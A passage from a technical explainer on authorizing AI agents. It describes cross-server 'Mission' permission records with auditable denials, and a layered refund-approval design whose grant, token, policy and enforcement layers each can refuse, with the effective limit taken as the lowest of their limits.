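2. That server's PDP finds no matching entry in the Mission. It denies the call, records the denial under the Mission's identifier, and indicates that the user could approve an expansion.
3. The agent's software requests the expansion, and the user sees how the new permission would differ from the current one.
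4. The user refuses. The Mission stays active with its original limits, and the agent still can't read the customer data.
5. A week later, a reviewer looks up the Mission and finds the approval, the permitted calls, the denied call and the refused expansion.

If the user had agreed, the server would have created a new Mission linked to the old one. The servers can use different identifiers for the same Mission to protect privacy. The reviewer then needs the server that holds the Mission to match the identifiers.

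The board-packet agent reads confidential data, may take in outside documents, and sends messages, so McGuinness wants separate checks on each part of its Mission, especially before anything leaves the company.

Every participating server has to trust whoever keeps the shared record, so Zagidulin and Caballero's objection to a common decision server applies here to some extent. But the Mission's keeper can't force the finance server to release data, because the finance server still applies its own policy. If an attacker took over the keeper, each server's own rules would limit the damage. McGuinness offers this as a design, without measurements, so how much work it would take to connect three companies' systems is unknown.

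### The refund through every layer

For order 1182, a shop that combined all the methods could work like this:

1. At 14:02 the manager approves the refund, and the shop stores the grant record.
2. At 14:59 the agent requests a token. The authorization server finds that the grant is active and signs a five-minute token for up to $50 on order 1182.
3. At 15:00 the agent requests a $48 refund. The PEP checks the token, the agent's proof and the amount without contacting another service.
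4. The PEP asks the PDP, which reads the order database, finds no reversed payment and no earlier refund, and returns Allow.
5. In a single database transaction, the PEP confirms that the grant is still active, reserves its one use, and stores a decision record with the inputs.
6. The PEP sends the refund to the payment processor, using the payment key that it alone holds and the idempotency key for the reserved use.
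7. The processor returns a receipt, and the shop marks the use as committed and records the outcome.

Putting the reservation and the decision record in the same transaction means that a crash can't save one without the other. It also takes only one trip to the database. Several of the layers repeat each other's checks:

| Layer | What it adds | What it duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Grant record | The manager's approval, and one place to cancel it | The order, limit and deadline in the token |
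| Token | Proof of the approved limits that a PEP can check offline | Nearly everything in the grant record |
| PDP | Current facts, such as a reversed payment | The checks on the order, amount and deadline |
| Use ledger | A reliable count, even after retries and crashes | Part of the order's `refunded` flag |
| Decision record | Evidence for replay | Copies of the action and the facts |
| PEP | The power to stop the call | Nothing |

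The $50 limit now exists in three places, and the copies may disagree. This is safe as long as every layer can refuse a call and none can overrule another's refusal:

effective limit = min(grant limit, token limit, policy limit)

If the shop lowers its policy limit to $30 at 14:59:30, the token still has a $50 limit, but the PDP refuses the $48 refund. If the manager instead approves a new limit of $80, the old token still blocks a $65 refund until the agent gets a new token. Outdated copies can therefore cause unnecessary refusals, but they can't raise the effective limit above the lowest copy. A developer who skips the PDP whenever the token is valid, to save time, removes this protection.

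Each layer that must approve a call adds another possible point of failure. If the refund needs four services that each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, all four are available 0.999⁴ = 99.6% of the time, which means about 35 hours of downtime a year, compared with nine for one service. The shop can reduce this downtime by running the policy engine inside the PEP and keeping the grants, use counts and decision records in one database.

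The shop could also drop the token, because its own PEP can read the grant. It should keep the token for the kettle from the separate seller, since the seller can verify the shop's signature but can't read the shop's database.
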